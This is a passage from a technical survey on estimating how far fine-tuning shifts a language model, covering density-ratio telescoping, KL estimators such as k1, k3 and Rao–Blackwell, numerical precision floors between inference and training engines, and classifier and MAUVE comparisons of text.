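In the one-dimensional example, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On Gaussians with 320 dimensions, telescoping accurately estimated a KL of 80 nats, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20. Both methods had an advantage there because Rhodes and colleagues used quadratic classifiers, and the log-ratio of two Gaussians is quadratic. In a harder test with neural networks and grids of handwritten characters, telescoping was still accurate at about 35 nats.

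The errors of the individual classifiers add up, as Chen and colleagues point out in their survey. A second problem is that each classifier learns from one pair of neighbors but has to be accurate on samples from the ends of the chain.

Suppose two Gaussians differ only in their means, with a KL of 200 nats, and nine evenly spaced waymarks divide the distance into ten steps. KL between equal-width Gaussians grows with the square of the distance, so neighbors are only 2 nats apart. But the ten log-ratios must still add up to an average of 200 nats over samples from the first distribution. The last classifier must contribute 38 of those nats, although nearly all the log-ratios in its training data lie between −6 and 6. A linear classifier would extrapolate correctly from that data, but a neural network might not.

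Rhodes and colleagues recognized this mismatch but did not find it to be a problem in their experiments. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) did find a problem when they built a chain with three waymarks between two well-separated Gaussians. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distributions but wrong on samples from the two Gaussians, and the sum of their log-ratio estimates was also wrong on those samples.

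### One classifier with many classes

Srivastava and colleagues propose training a single classifier on all the distributions at once. It sees samples from the two original distributions and from one or more auxiliary ones that overlap with both, and it guesses which distribution each sample came from. For every class $c$ it computes a score $h_c(x)$, and with equal class sizes the log-ratio is the difference between two scores:

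$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = h_p(x) - h_q(x).$$

The classifier trains on samples from every distribution, so it is never evaluated far from its training data. The auxiliary samples also fill the gap where the original distributions have almost no points. This multinomial method needed one auxiliary distribution in one dimension and at most five in higher dimensions. Telescoping needed up to 28 in one dimension and up to 15 in higher dimensions. The table gives both methods' estimates, in nats, for Gaussians.

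| Test | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, means 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, means 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, same means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 dimensions, same means | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 160 dimensions, different means | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
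| 320 dimensions, same means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimates never exceed 29 nats. It can't rank large changes, since it estimates 25 nats for true values of both 136 and 240. Someone who used it to monitor drift would see the estimate rise at first and then level off while the model kept changing. Telescoping is fairly accurate when the means coincide, as they did in the original Gaussian tests, but underestimates the true value by up to two thirds when they differ.

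The multinomial estimates are by far the closest, but they are 20 percent too high in one row and 10 percent too low in another. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no bounds, so an estimate can err in either direction. It remained reasonably accurate when the data no longer matched the quadratic form of the scores. With heavier-tailed distributions in 320 dimensions, for example, it gave 114 nats when the true value was 103. The choice of auxiliary distributions strongly affects the results, and the paper tests only three ways of constructing them.

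Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024) report in *Classification Diffusion Models* that telescoping can learn the distribution of handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They trained a multi-class classifier to recognize the level of noise added to an image. With the usual classification loss, its probabilities were accurate only for noise levels close to the correct one. The loss hardly changes whether a very unlikely class gets a probability of $10^{-20}$ or $10^{-60}$. But the log-ratio between two distant distributions depends on that difference, so the multinomial method could fail in the same way on complex data.

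Yadin and colleagues fixed the problem with an extra loss that trains the classifier's gradient to predict the added noise, which made the classifier's probabilities accurate at all noise levels. This loss relies on Gaussian noise and on gradients with respect to the input. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a text classifier would need a different extra loss.

### Continuous paths

With ever more waymarks, the chain becomes a continuous path of distributions $p_t$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the reference distribution to 1 at the other end. Choi and colleagues worked out this limit in 2022. The sum of log-ratios becomes an integral,

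$$\log r(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt,$$

and a single network learns the quantity inside it, which is how fast the log-density at $x$ changes as $t$ increases.

In theory every smooth path gives the same answer, but in practice the network is imperfect and the estimate depends heavily on the path. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, compared five standard paths on Gaussians. When the true value was 10 nats in 40 dimensions, the estimates ranged from 9.4 to 10.1. When it was 40 nats in 160 dimensions, they ranged from 31.5 to 41.7, and four of the five were too low. They attribute the difference to the variance of the rate of change along the path. The usual training loss leaves out this term, which is constant for a fixed path but differs between paths.

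Their method learns a path that makes the variance small. It estimated the true value of 40 nats as 40.6 when the weights on the two samples added up to 1. When the squares of the weights added up to 1 instead, the learned path gave 37.2, hardly better than the 37.1 from a standard straight path. The better version varied from task to task, so an evaluator who didn't know the true value would have no obvious way to choose between the two estimates.

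Other recent work tries to make these methods more stable or reduce the computation they need. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise to the paths to stabilize them. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole integral in one step, which avoids evaluating the network at many points along the path.

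Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, argue that intermediate distributions make training easier, but that the learned ratio must still be evaluated far from the training data. They propose bending the path of intermediate distributions so that it passes through, or stays longer near, the distribution to be averaged over. For reverse KL, that is the distribution of the fine-tuned model's responses.

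### What carries over to text

Amalanshu and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that start from real text and have a known answer. They converted encyclopedia articles from DBpedia into lists of 64 numbers and fitted a probability model to each of 14 categories, such as companies and artists. They then mixed the categories in different proportions to get pairs of distributions with known ratios and KLs of up to about 19 nats. The bent paths had lower errors than the original ones on average, with some exceptions. However, a method could pass this test and still fail on 500-token responses, because the test uses distributions of article summaries with at most a moderate KL.

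The first obstacle with text is making waymarks, because sentences can't be averaged like numbers. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues made waymarks by taking some positions from one sample and the rest from the other. This worked on their grids of characters because a grid with some characters swapped still looks like an ordinary grid. But a response that joins the first half of one answer to the second half of another usually has a visible break in the middle, and a classifier could learn to detect that break and little else.

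Language models allow a better version of telescoping if the evaluator can have the reference model continue a response that the fine-tuned model began. Waymark $k$ can then take its first $k$ tokens from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the reference model. Neighboring waymarks differ only in which model generated token $k+1$, so telescoping becomes the sum of token log-ratios. For reverse KL, this chain also avoids the mismatch that Srivastava and colleagues found, because each classifier trains on the same kind of prefix it is later applied to. Switching models every 50 tokens would require only ten classifiers for a 500-token response, but neighboring waymarks would differ more.

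Masking is another way to create intermediate text. Text diffusion models generate a passage by filling in masked tokens, and two models' outputs become more alike as more tokens are hidden. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a discriminator to estimate the ratio between a fast student model and its teacher at each level of masking. It uses the ratios as a training signal, without chaining them together. *Target Concrete Score Matching* (2025) adds learned ratios to pretrained text diffusion models. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 23.8 for a baseline to between 21.7 and 22.1, depending on which of three losses trained the ratio, an improvement of up to 0.09 nats per token. This suggests that learned ratios capture real information about text and that the choice of loss matters little in this setting,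 but ratio estimates can improve a model's predictions and still be biased.

Fine-tuning could supply the waymarks. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training. They can also create interpolated models by averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models in different proportions. Both kinds of model usually write coherent text, and each should differ only a little from the next in the chain. A search of arXiv for papers from 2024 onward found none that used either kind as waymarks for density ratio estimation, although one search could easily miss such work.

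The idea may have attracted little interest because anyone with the parameters of both models can compute the log-ratios directly, except for a reasoning model's final answer. An outsider might also build a chain from successive versions of a model that a provider keeps available, if the versions are close enough together.

Checkpoints would be just as valuable for testing the estimators. A developer could estimate the drift between two models from samples alone, with and without samples from the checkpoints in between, and compare both estimates with the exact log-ratios. This would test telescoping against a known answer on real language-model responses, which the Gaussian experiments cannot do.

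## Drift measured from known token probabilities

When token probabilities are known, KL divergence can be estimated without learning a density ratio, which makes this estimate the natural reference for checking learned estimators. It still has errors, because some ways of averaging the log-ratios are much noisier than others, and two programs can compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

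### Three estimators of reverse KL

All three estimators start with responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. The simplest, k1, is the plain average of log-ratios described earlier, which can be negative. John Schulman proposed a non-negative alternative in 2020, known as k3. For a single response, the two are

$$k_1 = \log r, \qquad k_3 = \log r + \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The inverse ratio $1/r$ averages 1 over the fine-tuned model's responses, so the extra term in k3, $1/r - 1$, averages zero and leaves the expected value unchanged. This term, known as a control variate, tends to be high when the log-ratio is low, so it can cancel some of the noise. Since $\log u$ never exceeds $u - 1$, setting $u = 1/r$ shows that k3 cannot be negative.

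In the mild three-response example, k1 is −0.18 for A, −0.41 for B and 1.10 for C, while k3 is 0.02, 0.09 and 0.43. Both average 0.157 nats over the fine-tuned model's responses, but the standard deviation of an estimate from a single response falls from 0.62 with k1 to 0.18 with k3.

Amini and colleagues proposed a third estimator, which replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with its average over the whole vocabulary:

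$$k_{\text{RB}} = \sum_t \sum_v \pi_{\text{ft}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum is the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions after a given prefix, so the only randomness comes from which prefixes are sampled. This method applies Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces an estimate with its conditional average. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's.

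In the earlier example, fine-tuning changes only how often a response opens with "Certainly", raising the rate from 10 to 40 percent while the other openings keep their relative proportions. A single response gives a k1 of either 1.39 or −0.41 nats, whereas the Rao–Blackwell estimate is 0.31 nats for every response, which is the exact KL. The method helps less when the models differ only after an unusual prefix, because the sample still has to contain that prefix.

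The extra computation is small because a model already computes its full next-token distribution to sample a token. But the evaluator needs that full distribution from both models at every position, whereas k1 needs only the probability each model assigns to the sampled token. An API that returns only the top 20 tokens can't provide the full distribution.

### Accuracy on a model trained to write positive film reviews

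Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model. Their reference model was a version of GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews. They trained it further with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better response in each of many pairs. They used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive review in each pair as better. For prompts, they took the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 other reviews, then sampled 4,000 completions of each prompt from the preference-trained model.

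The table shows the average estimate in nats, plus or minus one standard deviation, for different numbers of samples.

| Estimator | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (k1) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate with a tuned weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwell | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

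The value of 6.76 nats comes from about two million responses, so its sampling error is negligible. The Rao–Blackwell estimator has a standard deviation about a third lower than k1's, so k1 needs about twice as many responses for the same precision.

These standard deviations are for figures aggregated over prompts. If they describe the average over all 512 prompts, the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. That is plausible, because a normally distributed log-ratio with a KL of 6.76 nats would have a standard deviation of 3.7. An evaluator would then need about 1,300 responses to estimate the KL with a standard error of 0.1 nats using k1, and about 620 using the Rao–Blackwell estimator.

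### Why k3 fails

Unlike k1, k3 averages ratios, because it includes the term $1/r$. The variance of this term over the fine-tuned model's responses is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, where KL is now the forward KL. The proof is the one-line argument from the theory section with the two models swapped.

The largest values of $1/r$ come from responses that the reference model often wrote and the fine-tuned model hardly ever writes. In this experiment, those were negative reviews, and k3 was most erratic on neutral and negative prompts. The earlier example, in which response B falls from 30 to 1 percent, shows the same problem on a small scale. There, k3 is 25.6 for B and below 0.07 for the other two responses. A sample of 100 responses has a 37 percent chance of containing no B. When that happens, k3 averages about 0.06 nats and k1 about 0.35, compared with the true value of 0.317.

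Amini and colleagues attribute the bias in k3 to numerical instability in computing $1/r - 1$, but missing rare responses would have the same effect. The difference between k3 and k1 is the average of $1/r$ minus 1, so a gap of −0.48 nats means that $1/r$ averaged about 0.52 over the samples instead of 1. The measured standard deviation of 2.54 may also be too low. If the log-ratios were normal with a KL of 6.76 nats in both directions, the true standard deviation for an average over 512 prompts would be about 38.

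Giving the extra term a smaller weight prevents the damage but also removes the benefit. The best weight is the sum of the two KLs divided by the variance of $1/r$, which can grow exponentially with the drift. For large drift, the best weight is close to zero and the estimator is almost the same as k1. This fits the table, where the tuned version does no better than the plain average.

Computing k3 for each token and summing is safer than applying it once to the whole response. The sum stays unbiased, and the variance of the extra terms adds up over tokens instead of multiplying. Both versions fail, however, if the sampler excludes tokens that the reference model could produce. Suppose top-k sampling with k = 2 limits the fine-tuned model to A and C in the mild example, while the evaluator computes reference probabilities over the full vocabulary. The true KL between those two distributions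 is 0.52 nats, and k1 is correct on average, but k3 averages 0.22 because $1/r$ now averages 0.7 instead of 1.

Another error affects the KL figures that developers log during training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, makes several updates on responses sampled from a slightly older copy of the model. Amini and colleagues point out that open-source libraries average the older copy's log-ratio, reweighting the samples to match the current model. The result is too low by exactly the KL from the current model to the older copy. The paper also derives a Rao–Blackwell estimator for the gradient of the KL, which is used in training.

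### How far fine-tuning typically moves a model

A KL of 6.76 nats is hard to judge without values from other models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides these, including values for 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models.

Every model scored the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and no responses were sampled. The KL between two models was estimated as half the variance of their log-ratios across the texts. Each model needs only one pass over the texts and can then be compared with all the others. The results are in bits per byte of text.

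| Models compared | KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in the original training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Same design trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

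The last five rows are medians. By this measure, fine-tuning typically moves a model less than half the distance between two random models of the same type.

The figures work better as a ranking than as absolute amounts of drift. Half the variance equals the KL if the log-ratios are normally distributed and the texts come from one of the two models. This roughly holds for the film-review model's own responses, where half of 3.6² is 6.5, close to the measured 6.76. But the Pile texts come from neither model and cover many subjects. If fine-tuning left half the texts unchanged and lowered the log-probability of the other half by 0.1 nats per token, the log-ratios over 240 tokens would be 0 and −24. Half their variance would be 72 nats, three times the size of the larger log-ratio.

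The reported median of 0.40 bits per byte comes to about 270 nats for a text of average length (972 bytes), but the log-ratios need a standard deviation of only about 23 nats to produce it. The method also subtracts each model's average log-probability, so it would show no change if every text became less likely under a model by the same factor.

Kishino and colleagues found that other random selections from the Pile gave very similar results, but they did not test different kinds of text.

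Quantization can complicate comparisons between a deployed model and its original. Providers often use it to save memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. Quantizing to 8 bits moved the 50 models tested about as far as fine-tuning did in the 66 pairs. The effect was not random. Among eight Llama 2 models, the shifts across the 10,000 texts pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

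### How the shift is spread over tokens

An evaluator who has both models' next-token distributions can also see where in a response the drift occurs. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. The team studied two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B with different recipes, DAPO and SimpleRL. For each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they sampled 32 responses from each trained model and compared its next-token distributions with the original model's at every position.

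The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite under the top-p truncation used, was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. SimpleRL places stricter limits on how far training can move the model, but DAPO's changes were also concentrated in a minority of positions, even without a KL penalty. The pattern held with other top-p settings and with estimates of the full distributions.

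The divergence was highest on average near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, though individual responses varied widely. At most unchanged positions, the original model was confident of the next token. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the original model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed some where it was confident. The token itself was a poor predictor of how much a position had changed. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at strongly changed positions, but most of its occurrences had barely changed.

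Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed many more positions, and these were spread throughout the response. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce sparse change.

Total drift can be large even when few positions change. If 2 percent of the positions in a 500-token response have a KL of 0.5 nats each, the total is 5 nats, although the average is only 0.01 nats per token. An evaluator who checked 50 random positions would have a 36 percent chance of finding no change.

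Drift can also become less concentrated in a few tokens as a model moves further from its starting point. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the log-ratio between a model in training and its starting point. At step 5, the 1 percent of tokens with the largest log-ratios accounted for 78 percent of the total. By step 40, their share had fallen to 11 percent. The training method was failing in this run, so the figures may not describe successful fine-tuning.

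### The numerical floor

A model with unchanged parameters can appear to drift if two different programs compute its probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually uses an inference engine, such as vLLM, to sample responses quickly and a separate training engine to update the parameters. The two engines round numbers at different points and add them in different orders. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, makes the differences larger because its relative precision is only about 0.4 percent.

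The average log-probability difference per token between the inference and training engines is usually small, but a few tokens differ a lot. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of nearly 1 nat on extreme tokens in a small Qwen3 model. In one response from a larger Qwen3 model, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

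Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) measured the effect of number format alone by running the same Qwen3-0.6B parameters in BF16 and in 32-bit precision. The log-probabilities differed by 0.076 nats per token on average, and the largest difference in a batch was typically 1.83 nats. Differences were about 50 times as large for very improbable tokens as for common ones. When both runs used BF16 in the same software, the difference was exactly zero.

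Positive and negative differences only partly cancel when an evaluator adds up log-ratios. In the Hugging Face test, the signed average was −0.0105 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, this produces an apparent drift of about 5 nats between identical sets of parameters. Sampling more responses would measure this false drift more precisely but would not remove it.

Li and colleagues separated numerical error from real change by computing each token's log-probability a third time, using the training engine with the parameters that had generated the response. The difference between this value and the inference engine's is numerical error, and the difference between this value and the updated model's is real change. With an inference engine running in BF16, the numerical error was below 0.001 nats per token. With 8-bit numbers (FP8), it was about 0.02 nats per token and added up to 8.9 nats over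 long responses, more than the entire drift of the film-review model.

More precise number formats lower the noise floor for measured drift. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, sampled responses to competition mathematics problems and recomputed their probabilities in a training engine. With BF16, the gap between the sampled and recomputed probabilities of a whole response grew with the response's length. FP16, which also uses 16 bits but gives more of them to precision, made the gap about 24 times smaller.

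The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks in the two engines. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between the engines stayed close to zero in an ordinary model but included rare, very large values in a mixture-of-experts model.

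They describe each difference as a shift $\varepsilon$ in the token's log-odds. If the training engine gives the token probability $p$, the ratio of the two engines' probabilities is

$$p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

A shift of 0.1 in a token's logit changes the ratio by 0.1 percent if the token has a probability of 99 percent, but by about 10 percent if it has a probability of 1 percent. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, the average squared ratio for a single token was at least 22.9, where perfect agreement would give 1. That implies a chi-squared divergence of more than 21 between the model and itself, compared with 8.50 for the example in which C rises from 1 to 30 percent.

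The simplest remedy is to compute both models' probabilities with the same engine, number format and settings. If two engines are unavoidable, developers can make them perform identical calculations. VeXact, an inference engine built for the diagnostic study, matches the study's training engine bit for bit, and vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) applies the same numerical rules to both engines.

An estimate that takes both probabilities from one engine cannot detect that the deployed engine behaves differently. In the VeXact experiments, k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat for 700 training steps when both probabilities came from the training engine, even though the model's reward was already falling. Both estimates rose noticeably when one probability came from the inference engine instead. These estimates compared the model with a recent copy of itself, but estimates of drift from the original reference model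 would have the same limitation.

An evaluator can measure the floor by running the same model through both engines that the drift measurement will use and comparing the results. Testing only the reference model may not be enough, because the fine-tuned model can have a higher floor. In the Hugging Face experiment, the standard deviation of the differences grew from 0.043 to 0.244 nats per token in 50 training steps, because the updates moved the parameters away from values that BF16 can represent exactly.

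## Drift measured from text alone

An evaluator with text-only access usually trains a classifier on the models' responses or converts the responses into vectors and compares those. Both methods are very good at detecting that two models differ, but it is much less certain how well they measure the size of the difference.

### Telling Qwen's base and instruct versions apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize which language model had written a text. They used 10,000 texts from each model for training and another 1,000 for testing. Their main classifier was a fine-tuned version of LLM2vec, which converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. It read at most the first 512 tokens of each text. It was 96.8 percent accurate at telling the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruct version, which has had further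 training to follow instructions.

The two versions may have received different prompts, so this comparison may not measure drift alone. The paper describes no separate procedure for this pair. In its standard procedure, instruct models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and always chose the most probable token. Base models continued web pages from FineWeb, drawing tokens at random with a penalty for repetition. If the Qwen pair followed this procedure, the classifier could have succeeded just by telling chat answers from web articles, and its odds would reflect the difference in prompts as well as any drift.

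To test which cues distinguish models, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained new classifiers on the results. They did this for two groups of four models, the instruct versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral and the base versions, but not for this pair. Guessing within a group would be right 25 percent of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, instruct models | Accuracy, base models |
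|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Text paraphrased by another model | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only (bold, headings, lists) | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Text summarized by another model | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify most instruct models. Formatting also identifies many of them, but it hardly helps with base models, which mostly write plain text. Formatting is therefore probably a cue for telling the Qwen pair apart too, but a difference in formatting would be little evidence of whether fine-tuning had changed anything important.

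In a better controlled experiment from the same paper, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen base model on answers to UltraChat prompts, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told the two models apart 98.9 percent of the time. Fine-tuning can also make models more alike. After the team fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent.

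### What an accuracy is worth

A classifier's accuracy on equal numbers of texts from two models can't exceed (1 + total variation)/2, so an accuracy of 96.8 percent implies a total variation of at least 2 × 0.968 − 1, or 0.936. With 2,000 test texts, the accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so sampling error matters little.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts total variation (TV) into a minimum KL, which holds in both directions:

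$$\mathrm{KL} \ge -\ln(1-\mathrm{TV}^2).$$

For a total variation of 0.936, the minimum is 2.1 nats. An evaluator who knows the two error rates separately can do better. If the classifier attributes a share $p$ of the fine-tuned model's responses and a share $q$ of the reference model's responses to the fine-tuned model, the reverse KL is at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With equal error rates, $p$ is 0.968 and $q$ is 0.032, which gives 3.2 nats.

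| Accuracy | Total variation, at least | KL, at least | KL if error rates are equal, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 96.8% | 0.936 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

A classifier's accuracy gives no upper limit on the KL between two models. Suppose the models respond identically to 6.4 percent of prompts, and the classifier can almost always tell their other responses apart. It has to guess on the identical responses and gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is about 96.8 percent. If the KL on the other prompts is 10 nats, the average over all prompts is 9.4 nats. If it is 320 nats, the average is 300, and the accuracy is practically the same as before.

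Longer responses cause the same problem. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning raises the share of token A from 50 to 70 percent, the best possible classifier is about 97 percent accurate with 80 tokens per response, and the reverse KL is 6.6 nats. With 1,000 tokens, the KL is 82 nats and the best classifier makes fewer than one error in ten billion. It would score 100 percent on any realistic test set at either 1,000 or 10,000 tokens, even though the KL at 10,000 tokens is 823 nats.

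Accuracy can also be far too low, because a classifier may miss real differences. Sun and colleagues tried to separate two sets of responses from the same Llama model, one made by always choosing the most probable token and the other by random sampling. Accuracy was 59.6 percent, which implies a total variation of only 0.19. But the first method gives one fixed response per prompt, and random sampling will almost never reproduce several hundred tokens exactly. A classifier that knew each fixed response would therefore be right nearly every time, so the true total variation for long responses must be close to 1.

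Results also depend on the classifier. On the same texts from the four base models, accuracy was 66.0 percent with BERT, an older language model, and 87.3 percent with LLM2vec. An evaluator who upgrades the classifier between two audits could mistake the higher accuracy for drift.

### Why processing text can only lower a divergence

The bound from the error rates follows from the data processing inequality. If an evaluator applies the same procedure to both models' responses, the KL between the two sets of results can't exceed the KL between the responses. The procedure can be truncating, paraphrasing, embedding or classifying, and the inequality also holds for chi-squared and total variation.

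Divergence falls when processing gives the same result for responses with different density ratios. The merged result's ratio is the average of the original ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, which moderates extreme ratios. In the mild three-response example, the ratios for A, B and C are 0.833, 0.667 and 3, and the reverse KL is 0.157 nats. Merging A and B only lowers the KL to 0.154, because their ratios are similar. Merging B and C lowers it to 0.020, because C became three times as likely while B became less likely.

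An embedding represents a text of any length as a fixed number of values, often around a thousand. Language models learn to give similar embeddings to texts with similar wording or meaning. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may therefore have nearly identical embeddings, even if fine-tuning made one of them far more likely. A slight difference between embeddings is still enough to distinguish the texts in principle, so the embedding need not lose information. Information is lost when an estimator with limited data treats nearby embeddings as equivalent.

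The inequality applies to true divergences. An estimate from a finite sample of embeddings can still be too high, so an evaluator can't treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

### How MAUVE compares two collections of text

The best-known measure of this kind is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*. They designed it to measure how close a model's text is to human text, but it can compare any two collections of text. The default version has five steps.

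1. Convert every text in both collections into an embedding.
2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into 500 buckets with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. Count how many texts from each collection are in each bucket, add 1/2 to every count so that none is zero, and convert the counts into two distributions, $P$ and $Q$.
4. Form mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and calculate $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ for each.
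5. Convert each KL to $e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}}$, plot the pairs as a curve, and calculate the area under it.

The MAUVE score is the area under the divergence curve. It is 1 if the two distributions over buckets are identical and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common. MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, which keeps the KL divergences finite, as in the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

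The score has a minimum. If the two collections share no buckets, the area before smoothing is exactly 1/252, or about 0.004, whether the log-ratios behind the difference are 10 nats or 1,000. The constant 5 in the last step is a choice, and a different value would change every score but not the ranking.

MAUVE barely responds to rare changes. Suppose fine-tuning moves 1 percent of responses into buckets that the reference model never uses, and changes nothing else. The reverse KL is infinite, but the MAUVE score calculated from the exact probabilities is 0.999. Sampling noise can lower the score further than that. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) repeatedly compared 1,000 random user prompts with 1,000 others from the same collection and got an average score of 0.96. In the fine-tuning example, about 6 percent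 of responses would have to move to lower the exact score that far.

### Buckets, neighbors or a classifier

Pillutla and colleagues tested other ways to estimate the divergences from embeddings. One estimates the density ratio at each text by counting how many of its nearest neighbors come from each collection. Another trains a classifier on the embeddings and uses its odds to estimate the ratio. They compared the methods on text from four sizes of GPT-2, sampled in several ways, with human web text as the reference.

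All the methods ranked the systems in nearly the same order. With the best settings, their rank correlations with the default version were between 0.95 and 1, where 1 means identical rankings, and the classifier's was 0.979. The methods differed in close cases. Human judges and the default version both ranked the small GPT-2 above the medium one under plain random sampling, but the classifier version did not. The nearest-neighbor version worked only after the researchers reduced the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to a few, and 5 or 10 were enough to capture the main trends. With more than 100, its estimates could break the rule that a distribution gets no further from a mixture as its own share of the mixture grows. Pillutla and colleagues recommended buckets as the default because they need little compute or tuning.

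That advice suits ranking text generators, but the methods can agree on a ranking without any of them measuring divergence correctly. Each method had its own scaling constant (5 for buckets, 10 for nearest neighbors and 2.5 for the classifier), so the scores were never on a common scale. Smoothing alone raised medium GPT-2's score under random sampling from 0.373 to 0.446 without changing the ranking. According to the paper's theory for a related summary of the same curve, using more buckets loses less detail but leaves fewer texts in each, which increases the sampling error.

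A version that used model probabilities directly did much worse; its rank correlation with the default MAUVE was only 0.43. Nobody knows the probability that a human would write a given text, so the researchers substituted the probabilities of the largest GPT-2. An evaluator with both models' probabilities needs no such substitute, so this result isn't evidence against known log-ratios.

Seegmiller and Preum more recently tested MAUVE as a measure of shift in user prompts rather than model responses. They compared prompts sent to OpenAI models at different times, by different user groups and from different places. The average scores were 0.54 across time, 0.61 across user groups and 0.05 across places. They then fine-tuned models on one set of prompts and tested them on another, against models fine-tuned on data that matched the test. The mismatched models lost 44 percent of comparisons across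 time but 87 percent across user groups, even though the MAUVE scores indicated a smaller shift across user groups. Part of this gap may come from the design, because both models in the time comparisons were trained on data from some of the same months.

### Residual energy-based models

Language researchers were already using learned density ratios in 2020, to correct a model's mistakes. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, trained a classifier to tell human continuations of a passage from those of a fixed language model. They then multiplied the language model's probability for each continuation by the classifier's odds:

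$$P(y) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)\,e^{s(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{LM}}[e^{s}].$$

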